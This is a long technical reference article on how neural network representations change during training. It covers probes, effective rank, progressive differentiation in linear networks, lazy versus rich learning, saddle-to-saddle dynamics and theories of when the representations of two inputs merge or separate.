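# Do neural network representations become finer over training?

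## What a representation is and what it means for it to become finer

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers. A basic layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and the full list of activations for one network input is that layer's *representation* of the input. The list can be pictured as a point, so a layer that outputs 512 numbers represents each photograph as a point in 512-dimensional space, and a thousand photographs form a cloud of a thousand points.

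Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own vector at each layer. Many studies look only at the last token's vector. As Li, Agrawal and colleagues explain in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), this vector draws on the whole preceding text, and the model predicts the next token directly from it.

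Training changes the weights in many small steps that lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. As the weights change, the points for the same photographs move. To track this movement, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different moments in training, and run the same inputs through each one. Li and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 and Pythia, two openly released families of language models. The timing of the last checkpoint can matter. In *grokking*, a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, so a study that stopped at a good fit would miss the generalization.

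Whether training makes representations *finer* depends on what "finer" means, and the literature has at least four meanings for it. A simple readout may recover more distinctions from the representation. Groups of inputs may lie further apart relative to the scatter within each group. The representations may spread over more directions. Or the rest of the network may divide the representation space into more regions that it handles differently. Each meaning has its own measure, and a network can score higher on some measures and lower on others over the same period of training.

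### Distinctions that a readout can use

The standard tool here is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter collects the activation vectors $h$ at one layer and fits a separate classifier, softmax$(Wh+b)$, to predict some label from them. Fitting the probe changes only $W$ and $b$, not the network. If the probe does well on inputs it has not seen, the label is a usable distinction at that layer. On ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest point measured.

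A layer can only pass on or discard information about its input, so depth improves the format of that information, not the amount. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but only the picture is useful to someone who needs to recognize the lion and run away.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, turned the idea into a quantity. For a representation $Z$ and a label $Y$,

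$$I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) - L_{CE},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $L_{CE}$ is the test loss of a decoder that predicts $Y$ from $Z$. Ten equally likely classes carry 3.32 bits, so a decoder with a test loss of 0.32 bits has found 3 usable bits. The more familiar mutual information between input and representation is a poor substitute. If every input gets a vector of its own, the vector identifies the input however training has arranged the points, and the measure is blind to the arrangement. The price of $I_u$ is that it depends on the decoder. Kleinman and colleagues used a small nonlinear network, which can recover distinctions that a linear probe would miss.

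A good probe score is also weak evidence about training without the untrained network's score for comparison. Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights already cut probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

### Separation relative to noise

A second measure divides the distance between the means of two groups by the spread within them. The spread is the "noise", although most trained networks are deterministic in use. It comes mostly from differences among inputs of the same kind, such as two photographs of the same breed of dog under different light, and slightly from rounding error.

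If the noise is Gaussian and equal in both groups, and the groups are equally common, this ratio determines the lowest error rate a linear probe can reach. The best threshold is halfway between the means, and its error rate is $\Phi(-r/2)$, where $r$ is the ratio (the distance between the means in standard deviations) and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 2 gives about 16% error, and a ratio of 4 gives about 2%.

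Only noise along the line between the two means counts in that formula. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) derived a more general version for a linear readout that has to learn many two-way tasks with the same underlying variables. Four geometric quantities determine its average error: how strongly the activity responds to the variables, how separate the directions for different variables are, how much noise lies along those directions, and how many dimensions the activity spans. Response strength and dimensionality matter when the readout has few training examples, but their contribution falls to zero as examples accumulate. Noise along the coding directions causes error that more data cannot remove. A ratio that uses the total spread in all directions can therefore make two groups look thoroughly mixed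 when a probe would separate them easily.

### Dimensions in use

A cloud of points in a 512-dimensional space may in practice be almost flat. *Effective rank* measures this. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced it as a version of matrix rank that can take fractional values. The recipe starts from the covariance matrix of the points, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

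$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Effective dimensionality equals 1 when a single direction carries all the variance and $d$ when $d$ directions carry equal amounts. Del Giudice (2020) interprets it as the number of equally important, unrelated directions that would be equivalent to the actual, unequal set.

Published values are not always comparable, because the same name is used for different calculations. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) popularized a version for image models that takes shares of the singular values of the data matrix. These are in effect square roots of the variances, so weak directions get more weight than in the covariance formula above. Li and colleagues use the name RankMe for the covariance formula itself. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports both kinds, and rescales every coordinate to unit variance before computing the covariance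 kind. Another common measure, the participation ratio $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, is never larger than the effective rank, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out. The result also depends on which points are included. The covariance of a pooled set is the sum of a within-group part and a between-group part, but the effective rank of the pooled set can exceed the sum of the effective ranks of the two parts, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes.

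A representation can use more dimensions without making more usable distinctions. Garrido and colleagues found that high rank was necessary for good probe accuracy in their image models but did not guarantee it, and they advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same training method. A layer can also store more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*, but the features then interfere with each other. Effective rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so it cannot be used to count the features stored this way.

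### Regions and attractors

The fourth sense concerns what the network does with the points. Its basic tool is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives that describes how much a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly in each direction. Where the Jacobian is large, the layer amplifies small differences between inputs. Where it is close to zero in every direction, nearby inputs all produce nearly the same output and so form a single stable region. Language models have such regions, which a later section covers.

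When a map takes its own output as its next input, an *attractor* is a point that nearby points move toward, and its *basin* is the set of starting points that end there. For example, pressing a calculator's square-root key repeatedly takes any positive number to 1, so 1 is the attractor and the positive numbers are its basin. Some memory models and autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) can run this way. An ordinary classifier or language model applies each layer once, so for those networks "basin" loosely means a region that successive layers contract.

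One way to count is to run the map from many starting points and tally the distinct end points. Another is to move in a straight line from one activation vector to another and tally the jumps in the network's output. Both methods require choosing how close two results must be to count as one, and that choice can determine the answer.

### One example, several verdicts

A hypothetical classifier sorts pictures of two cat breeds and two dog breeds into cats and dogs. At some layer, each breed forms a round cloud at one corner of a rectangle. During training, the long side, which separates the classes, grows from 1 to 10, and the short side, which separates the breeds within each class, shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. The noise, as a standard deviation in each direction, falls from 0.2 to 0.01.

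| Measure | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | The breeds or the cloud look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between breeds | 0.5 | 0.1 | coarser |
| Distance between breeds, divided by noise | 2.5 | 10 | finer |
| Error of a linear probe for breed | 10.6% | about 3 in 10 million | finer |
| Effective rank | 1.78 | 1.001 | coarser |
| Groups at least 0.2 apart | 4 | 2 | coarser |
| Groups at least 5 noise widths apart | 2 | 4 | finer |

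The breeds have moved closer together but have become far easier to tell apart, because the noise shrank twentyfold while the distance between breeds shrank only fivefold. If the noise had stopped shrinking at 0.1, the ratio of distance to noise would have fallen to 1 and the probe would be wrong about 31% of the time. A plot of the late checkpoint would look much like *neural collapse*, the late-training pattern in which each class shrinks towards one point, and a reader could not tell from the plot alone whether the breeds had become easier or harder to distinguish.

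Effective rank, computed from singular values, drops from 1.94 to 1.06 because the class direction now holds 99.99% of the variance. The drop disappears if we rescale each coordinate first and the two coordinates line up with the sides of the rectangle. Effective rank is then exactly 2 at both checkpoints.

Real networks also keep useful distinctions in directions of low variance. Li and colleagues tested the final representations of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on SciQ, a set of science questions. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, accuracy fell from 0.970 to 0.155. Removing only those ten directions left accuracy at 0.966, so the directions that dominate effective rank were nearly irrelevant to the answers, at least on this test.

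### What "conflated" can mean

A deterministic layer gives equal outputs for equal inputs. If two pictures reach a layer as exactly the same vector, and the later layers receive only that vector, then no training of the later layers can separate them. The network can learn to distinguish the pictures only if an earlier layer changes.

Exact merging is very rare. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard language model almost surely never gives two different prompts the same last-token vector. The squared distance between the two vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights separate the prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the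 zero set with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient steps. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair with the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

The theorem guarantees only that the distance is above zero, and it assumes exact arithmetic, while real models round. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs with nearly identical final vectors and found them in repetitive text. They gave the model Gemma 7B two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other. When the strings reached about 50 digits, the final vectors differed by little more than rounding error. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Natural prompts like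 those Nikolaou and colleagues sampled are rarely this repetitive, so the two results are compatible.

The vectors that matter for training are close together but not identical. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) calls two tokens collapsed at a layer if their average vectors lie within a tolerance $\delta$ of each other. If the next block can stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, and the task needs outputs that are $C$ apart, then at least one output must miss its target by $(C - L\delta)/2$ or more. The cat and dog breeds are 0.1 apart at the late checkpoint, so producing outputs 1 apart requires a tenfold stretch. That stretch also enlarges the noise tenfold, so the ratio of gap to noise stays at 10 and the breeds remain distinct. If the noise were as large as the gap, the same stretch would mostly amplify irrelevant differences.

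In this reference, *conflated inputs* are inputs whose representations are so close, relative to noise, that later layers treat them alike. Conflation in this sense is a matter of degree, and later layers can undo it. Jaiswal and colleagues write that a distinction erased by intermediate layers is lost to all later layers, which is true when the representations become identical. But in a one-billion-parameter model they measured, pairs such as *ibuprofen* and *acetaminophen* stayed very close through most of the layers and then moved apart in the last few, so the middle layers had not made them identical.

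## Why broad distinctions are learned before narrow ones

A network with very small initial weights sends every input to nearly the same point, close to zero. Training then pulls the points apart, often separating large groups first and the members of each group later. Rogers and McClelland saw this in simulations of a nonlinear network that learned facts about living things. Its hidden representations first divided animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one species from another. Researchers usually call this order *progressive differentiation*.

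Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained the order by solving a simpler network exactly. Their network has two layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, so its output is $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, which a single matrix could also compute. Training is still nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

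### Splitting the data into modes

One of their simulations has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own (only the canary can fly). The network receives an item's identity and has to output its properties.

The theory starts from the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes:

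$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top.$$

In each mode, $v_\alpha$ places every item on a scale, for instance with animals positive and plants negative. The vector $u_\alpha$ lists the properties that go with the scale (animals move, plants have roots), and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures the mode's strength.

For these data, counting shared properties is enough to find the strengths. Each item has three properties and shares two with the other item in its kingdom and one with each item in the other kingdom. The squared strength of a split is, up to a common factor, the sum of an item's overlaps with its own side (including itself) minus the sum of its overlaps with the other side. Animals against plants gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. Canary against salmon gives 3 − 2 = 1, as does oak against rose. Another mode, with a squared strength of 7, has the same value for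 all four items, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

The same calculation shows that the broad split is stronger whenever a canary has more in common with a salmon than with an oak. Saxe and colleagues proved more generally that broader distinctions always have larger singular values in data from a branching process, in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally flip at a branch. They also constructed similarity patterns in which an intermediate or narrow level has the largest singular values. So in this theory, networks learn stronger distinctions before weaker ones, which means broad before narrow when the data is organized like a family tree.

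### How one mode grows

Let $c$ be the strength with which the first layer transmits a mode, and $d$ the strength with which the second layer does. Saxe and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and small initial weights. The modes then evolve almost independently, and each follows

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s-cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s-cd),$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. Each layer learns in proportion to the other layer's weight, so a mode that neither layer transmits yet makes very slow progress. Small initial weights also keep $c$ and $d$ roughly equal. The network's overall strength for the mode, $a = cd$, then obeys

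$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

While $a$ is small, the right-hand side is about $2sa$, which means exponential growth at a rate proportional to $s$. Growth stops as $a$ approaches $s$. The full solution is an S-shaped curve from the starting value $a_0$ up to $s$:

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

A mode takes a time of about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$ to grow from a small strength $\epsilon$ to within $\epsilon$ of $s$. Apart from the logarithm, the network learns a mode of strength $s$ in a time of order $1/s$. The mode reaches the halfway point at time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/a_0 - 1)$.

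In a network with a single weight matrix, the strength $b$ of each mode instead obeys $\tau\, db/dt = s - b$, so every mode approaches its final value $s$ at the same relative rate. The table compares the two networks with $\tau = 1$ and a starting strength of 0.01. The strengths 4, 2 and 1 are round numbers that could represent distinctions between kingdoms, classes and species.

| Mode strength | Half-learning time, two layers | Half-learning time, one layer | Share learned at $t=1$, two layers | Share learned at $t=1$, one layer |
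|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 88% | 63% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.69 | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.68 | 7% | 64% |

Both networks end with the same input-output map, but only the two-layer network goes through a period when it separates kingdoms well but barely separates species. These periods last longer in deep trees. In the branching model, if each branch point has many descendants, the learning time for a level grows roughly as the square root of the number of nodes at that level. With four branches at every node, each level takes about twice as long to learn as the one above it.

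### Items that wait for their mode

The theory also describes the hidden layer, where item $i$ has the coordinate $\sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_{\alpha i}$ along mode $\alpha$, up to a rotation. The canary and the salmon differ in only one mode, so their representations are $\sqrt{2a}$ apart, where $a$ is the current strength of that mode. Until the network learns that mode, the two representations are nearly identical.

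A mode's starting strength can't be exactly zero in both layers, or the mode would never grow. With a starting strength of 0.01 and a final strength of 1, the gap between the two animals widens from 0.14 to 1.41. Without noise, a linear probe could distinguish them from the first step. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each direction, the probe's error falls from 36% to 0.02%. In the sense defined earlier, the animals start out conflated and training separates them.

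Sharing a representation can cause temporary errors in the network's output. Suppose the network has learned the uniform mode and the animal-plant mode but not yet the canary-salmon mode. It outputs 0.5 for "can fly" for both animals, although the training data never contained a flying salmon. The estimate for the salmon rises to about 0.5 and later falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations, and they proved that the one-layer network never makes them. The total error over all items and properties still falls throughout training.

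The network also generalizes new facts more narrowly as training proceeds. If an experimenter teaches it that a pine has some new property, and adjusts only the weights to that property's output, the network extends the property to items whose hidden representations resemble the pine's. These include nearly all items early in training, but only the pine's close relatives later.

Effective rank falls before it rises during the same process. If the three modes in the table are the only ones, the effective rank of the hidden layer starts at 3, because the modes have equal strength. It falls to about 1.45 at $t = 0.8$, when the strongest mode dominates, and then rises to 2.60. By this measure the representation first becomes coarser, even though no two items ever move closer together.

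Some distinctions never emerge. Saxe and colleagues hid categories in noisy tables of objects and features and derived a threshold for learning them. Whether a category is learned depends on its size and on how much more common its features are inside it than outside. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 objects and 40 features is just large enough to be learned. By the same formula, a category of 30 objects and 30 features would not appear in the learned modes.

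### Lazy and rich learning

This account assumes small initial weights, and the stages are more distinct when those weights are smaller. A mode takes $2.2\,\tau/s$ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, whatever its starting value, but the delay before this rise grows as the starting value shrinks. With a starting value of 0.01, the mode of strength 2 begins its rise before the mode of strength 4 has finished. With a starting value of one millionth, the stronger mode reaches 90% at $t = 2.2$ and the weaker one does not reach 10% until $t = 3.1$, so the loss curve has a flat stretch between two drops.

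Large initial weights can remove the stages. Suppose a mode starts with strength $c = 10$ in the first layer and $d = 0$ in the second, and the target strength is 1. The equations for $c$ and $d$ keep $c^2 - d^2$ constant, so training ends with $d$ near 0.1 and $c$ at about 10.0005. The second layer learns the task while the representation changes by only 0.005%. The speed of learning depends on $c^2 + d^2 \approx 100$, which is the same for strong and weak modes, so the network learns them at the same time, as a one-layer network does.

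Researchers call training of this kind *lazy*, and training that reshapes the hidden layers *rich*. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) explain in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks* that strong random weights in a wide nonlinear network already spread the inputs over many directions, so changing the readout is enough for many tasks. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, with a suitable initialization, the hidden representations stay essentially random even though training can change every weight. A lazy network can therefore become much more accurate without its representations becoming finer, because they already contained the distinctions it needs.

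Real networks mostly fall in between. Farrell and colleagues describe experiments on recurrent networks in which the random part of the initial weights persisted through training, while the learned change had roughly as many dimensions as the task. The initial weights also affect the final geometry. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of linear networks on the same data. Pairs that started with small weights ended with nearly the same pattern of similarities between items, while pairs that started with large weights ended with different patterns despite learning the same input-output map.

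### How far the account carries to nonlinear networks

Nobody has an exact solution like the one above for most nonlinear networks, so theorists look for a more general pattern called *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. A saddle is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. In the linear network, the weights are at a saddle when they encode the strongest few modes perfectly and the others not at all. Training stays near the saddle, where the loss is almost flat, until the next mode has grown enough to noticeably affect the loss. Then the loss drops and training moves towards the next saddle.

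*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that when the initial weights have a very small size $\rho$, training stays near each saddle for a time of order $\ln(1/\rho)$ and then moves to the next in a time of order one. If time is divided by $\ln(1/\rho)$, a mode of strength $s$ switches on at $1/(2s)$, which matches the half-learning formula for tiny starting values. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the noise from training on random batches does not change the sequence much.

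The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks in which training moves from simple to complex solutions. Simple solutions need few neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how networks with a common nonlinearity (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) leave the saddle at the origin. Along the best escape direction, one singular value in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times larger than any other, a factor of 2 at layer 16. This supports the idea that training begins with very few directions, but it covers only the escape from the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks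 by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

Whether a network learns in stages also depends on its architecture. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares two forms of a simplified attention layer. One learns the eigenvectors of the data one at a time, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The other has no intermediate saddles, and its loss falls in a single sharp drop.

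In nonlinear networks, factors other than a mode's strength also affect when the network learns it. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* introduces the leap, roughly the largest number of new input variables that a network must discover at once. The paper conjectures that learning time grows as the input dimension raised to the power of the leap (or squared, if the leap is less than 2), and proves a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. With 100 input dimensions, a function with a leap of 4 would take about 10,000 times as long to learn as one with a leap of 2. A network could therefore be late to learn a distinction that depends on a combination of several variables, even if that distinction accounts for much of the data.

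The clearest experiments come from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. A typical method takes two random crops of each photograph and trains the network to give them similar output vectors, called embeddings, while keeping the embeddings of the whole set diverse. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a linear version of one such method, Barlow Twins. Direction $j$ of the embedding stays small until a critical time

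$$\tau_j = \frac{-\ln\!\big(s_j^2(0)\,\gamma_j\big)}{8\gamma_j},$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the strength of the corresponding pattern shared between crops and $s_j(0)$ its initial weight. The form is the familiar one, a logarithm divided by a strength. Here, though, the stages come from the loss function and appear even with a single layer of weights. In a simulation with ten embedding dimensions, the loss started near 10 and fell by one each time the network learned a direction.

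Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with three self-supervised methods, Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. With small initial weights, all three showed distinct steps in both the hidden layers and the embeddings, and each step added one dimension. With standard initial weights, the steps were less distinct, and in two of the methods dimensions seemed to be added a few at a time. A fourth method, BYOL, did not readily show steps. These results are good evidence that representations become finer in the sense of using more dimensions. Simon and colleagues did not test whether the early dimensions separate broad kinds of object and the later ones separate narrow kinds.

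*Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) reports a similar order in an image classifier trained with labels. Chen and Bonner projected the activations from every earlier epoch (one pass through the training images) onto the principal components of a fully trained ResNet-50. High-variance components were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some low-variance ones did not settle until the last epochs. Single neurons showed no such order. The result comes from a conference abstract and may partly be a measurement artifact, since a small drift in the network disturbs a low-variance direction more than a high-variance one. It also concerns variance, not the breadth of categories. A later section covers a more direct test, the order in which language models learn word categories.

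The linear theory seems to predict correctly that practical networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones, but to overstate how sharply the stages are separated. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) similarly states that staged learning appears "less exactly" in nonlinear and attention-based models.

### Whether the order depends on gradient descent

The equations above describe gradient descent, but a network can fit the same data with other learning rules. *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) compared a family of these rules on a two-layer linear network. One parameter sets the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer. The other adds Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, or its opposite, anti-Hebbian learning. Setting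 both parameters to zero gives gradient descent. The network learned 15 properties of eight plants and animals that formed a hierarchy, and the inputs contained no information about which items were related.

Many of the learning rules in the family reached zero training error, but only those close to gradient descent showed clear progressive differentiation. Gradient descent passed through four stages. A rule with inhibitory feedback, modeled on theories of predictive coding in the brain, learned every level except the finest at about the same time. Strong Hebbian learning reduced the error quickly, much as a one-layer network does, but its hidden representations did not reflect the hierarchy at all. Strong anti-Hebbian learning did not reach zero error in the time available and separated only the broad categories.

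Some learning rules even lead a network to learn narrow distinctions first. Cao and colleagues found this in a network with strong positive feedback and a little anti-Hebbian learning, which learned the differences between close relatives such as oak and pine before broader ones. When they taught this network a new fact about the oak, it did not generalize according to the hierarchy, even at the end of training. A network can therefore reach low error without learning broad distinctions first or forming a hierarchical representation.

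It remains uncertain how much gradient descent differs from other learning rules in this respect. Cao and colleagues used only one task and linear networks, and they note that Hebbian learning might well produce progressive differentiation if the inputs were hierarchical. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) simulated four of the same alternative rules on another task and found that all of them learned along the same modes as gradient descent, only at different speeds. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' results, because rules can share modes and still learn them in a different order or all at once.

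## What decides whether two inputs are pulled apart or merged

The exact theory in the previous section covers linear networks. To study nonlinear networks, Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, consider only two inputs whose representations are close together. They ask whether training pushes those representations apart or brings them closer.

Whether training pulls two inputs apart or merges them depends largely on their target outputs, because the later layers form a continuous function. If two inputs have nearly the same representation but need different outputs, the later layers can't easily produce both, so the representations have to move apart. When two inputs need the same output and the network already gets one of them right, training can correct the other by moving its representation towards the first, so the two tend to merge.

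### Equations for two nearby points

The layers up to any given hidden layer form an encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and the layers after it form a decoder, which turns the representation into a prediction. Van Rossem and Saxe assume that the network is large enough for both to behave like arbitrary smooth functions. A smooth function is almost linear over a short distance, so one Jacobian describes how the encoder treats the difference between the two inputs, and another does the same for the decoder. The theory applies gradient descent to these two Jacobians directly instead of to the weights. Real networks aren't guaranteed to behave this way, so support for the assumption has to come from the experiments. The architecture matters only through two effective learning rates, $1/\tau_h$ for the encoder and $1/\tau_y$ for the decoder.

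Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the inputs, $\Delta y$ the difference between their targets, $dh$ the difference between their representations and $dy$ the difference between the predictions. If the representations only move towards or away from each other, without rotating, three numbers describe the whole process. They are the squared distances $\|dh\|^2$ and $\|dy\|^2$ and an alignment term, $w = \|dy\|^2 - dy\cdot\Delta y$:

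$$\frac{d}{dt}\|dh\|^2 = -\frac{1}{\tau_h}\|\Delta x\|^2\,w$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|dy\|^2 = -w\left(\frac{1}{\tau_y}\|dh\|^2+\frac{1}{\tau_h}\|\Delta x\|^2\frac{\|dy\|^2}{\|dh\|^2}\right)$$

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{1}{2\tau_y}\left(3w-\|dy\|^2+\|\Delta y\|^2\right)\|dh\|^2-\frac{1}{2\tau_h}\|\Delta x\|^2\,\frac{(\|dy\|^2+w)\,w}{\|dh\|^2}$$

The first equation implies that the representations move apart when $w$ is negative and together when it is positive. If the output is a single number, $w = dy\,(dy-\Delta y)$. This is negative when the predictions differ in the right direction but by too little, and positive when they differ by too much or in the wrong direction. If the targets are equal, $w$ is $\|dy\|^2$, which is never negative, so the representations can't move apart.

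The equations are the same as those of a two-layer linear network whose layers have different learning rates, so they produce the same early plateau when the initial weights are small.

### Where the distance ends up

The equations have one stable end state:

$$\|dh\|^2 = \tfrac12 A_{\text{high}} + \sqrt{\tfrac14 A_{\text{high}}^2 + A_{\text{low}}^2}.$$

Let $e$ be the encoder's initial gain, the factor by which it stretches the difference between the inputs, and $g$ the decoder's initial gain. Then

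$$A_{\text{high}} = \left(e^2 - \frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,g^2\right)\|\Delta x\|^2, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\;\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta y\|.$$

With small initial weights, both gains are close to zero, so $A_{\text{high}}$ nearly vanishes and the squared distance between the representations ends close to $A_{\text{low}}$. It is then proportional to the distance between the inputs times the distance between the targets. If the targets are four times as far apart, the representations end up twice as far apart. If the targets are equal, the representations merge or nearly merge. With large initial weights and a stronger encoder than decoder, $A_{\text{high}}$ dominates, so the final distance mostly reflects the inputs and the random initial weights, as in lazy learning.

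The table applies the formula to two inputs that are 1 apart, with equal learning rates for encoder and decoder.

| Difference between targets | Final distance, small gains ($e=0.1$, $g=0.2$) | Final distance, large gains ($e=3$, $g=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.11 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since representations that start far apart strain the linear approximation.

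Two inputs with the same target merge only if the encoder's gain starts out weaker than the decoder's, after weighting by the learning rates. Training keeps a weighted difference between the squared gains constant, just as it kept $c^2-d^2$ constant in the linear network. To give both inputs the same output, training only has to bring one of the gains to zero, and the initially weaker gain is the one that gets there. If that is the decoder's gain, the decoder learns to ignore the difference between the representations, and they stay apart.

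When the targets differ, a distance of zero is also an end state, but it is unstable. Two points stay together if they coincide exactly, but any small gap between them grows.

### How well the theory fits

Van Rossem and Saxe first tested the theory on a dataset of just two points. They trained a 20-layer network with 500 units per layer, and variants with convolutions, skip connections, dropout, fewer layers, narrower layers or other activation functions. For each network they fitted the two effective learning rates and compared the three predicted curves with the measured ones. The curves matched well in every variant. Equations with two free constants might fit many simple curves, so they also tried four altered versions of the equations. The squared error was 0.92 for the original equations and between 2.99 and 16.61 for the altered ones.

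They then used the XOR task, which has four inputs, two for each output, and no straight line that separates the two pairs. With small initial weights, the 20-layer network merged the two inputs in each pair, as predicted. With large initial weights, it merged neither pair. A two-layer network with small initial weights merged only one of the pairs, apparently because such a network is too constrained to count as an arbitrary smooth function.

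In another experiment, a five-layer network received small images of a blob, and a context signal determined whether the target was the blob's horizontal or vertical position. When the initial weights were small, the network's representation of the possible positions collapsed from a square to a line in each context, because only one coordinate affected the target. The representation remained a square when the initial weights were large.

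The theory fails when the initial weights are very large, because the two representations start too far apart for the linear approximation. They are also too far apart in early layers, even when the weights are small, because each layer brings them closer together and they have passed through only a few. In the 20-layer network, the theory was accurate only in the second half of the layers. It also fitted poorly when the network was trained with Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, although the final arrangements of points still agreed with the predictions.

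Larger datasets are a more serious problem for the theory, because every point interacts with many others. The theory can predict that A ends up near B and B near C, but A far from C, which is geometrically impossible. For a network trained on handwritten digits, van Rossem and Saxe corrected such conflicts with a smoothing step that they call somewhat arbitrary. The predicted distances between 100 digits then had a correlation of 0.70 with the measured ones, or 0.51 without the pairs that show the same digit. So the theory explains more than why images of the same digit cluster, but it leaves much of the arrangement unexplained.

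### Input histories that merge

In a recurrent network, mergers can do more than simplify the representation. The network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, each time updating a hidden vector that is all it retains of the sequence so far. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on the streaming parity task. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the correct output is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

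Their network had 100 hidden units and small initial weights. They trained it on all strings of up to ten symbols (about two thousand strings), using plain gradient descent and no regularization. Although the training loss did not penalize errors on longer strings, the trained network solved the task for strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

Van Rossem and Saxe treated the network's hidden vector after it reads each string as a state. They counted two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of the representations. Adding a symbol to a string moves the network from one state to another. If every such move leads to a state already found, the network acts as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For parity, two states are enough, because a 1 switches between "odd" and "even" and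 a 0 changes nothing.

The network had few states at the start of training, and the number grew until the states formed a complete branching tree of the training strings. As it grew, the training loss fell, but the loss on longer strings did not. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged to make the automaton finite, the loss dropped suddenly for all lengths at once.

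In the experiment, two representations merged only when their strings required the same outputs whatever symbols followed. The strings 1 and 010 meet this condition because both contain an odd number of ones, but 1 and 11 don't, because they already need different outputs. The condition held for all 103,460 pairs that merged. The average distance between representations never fell during training, so the mergers were not a side effect of all the representations moving closer together.

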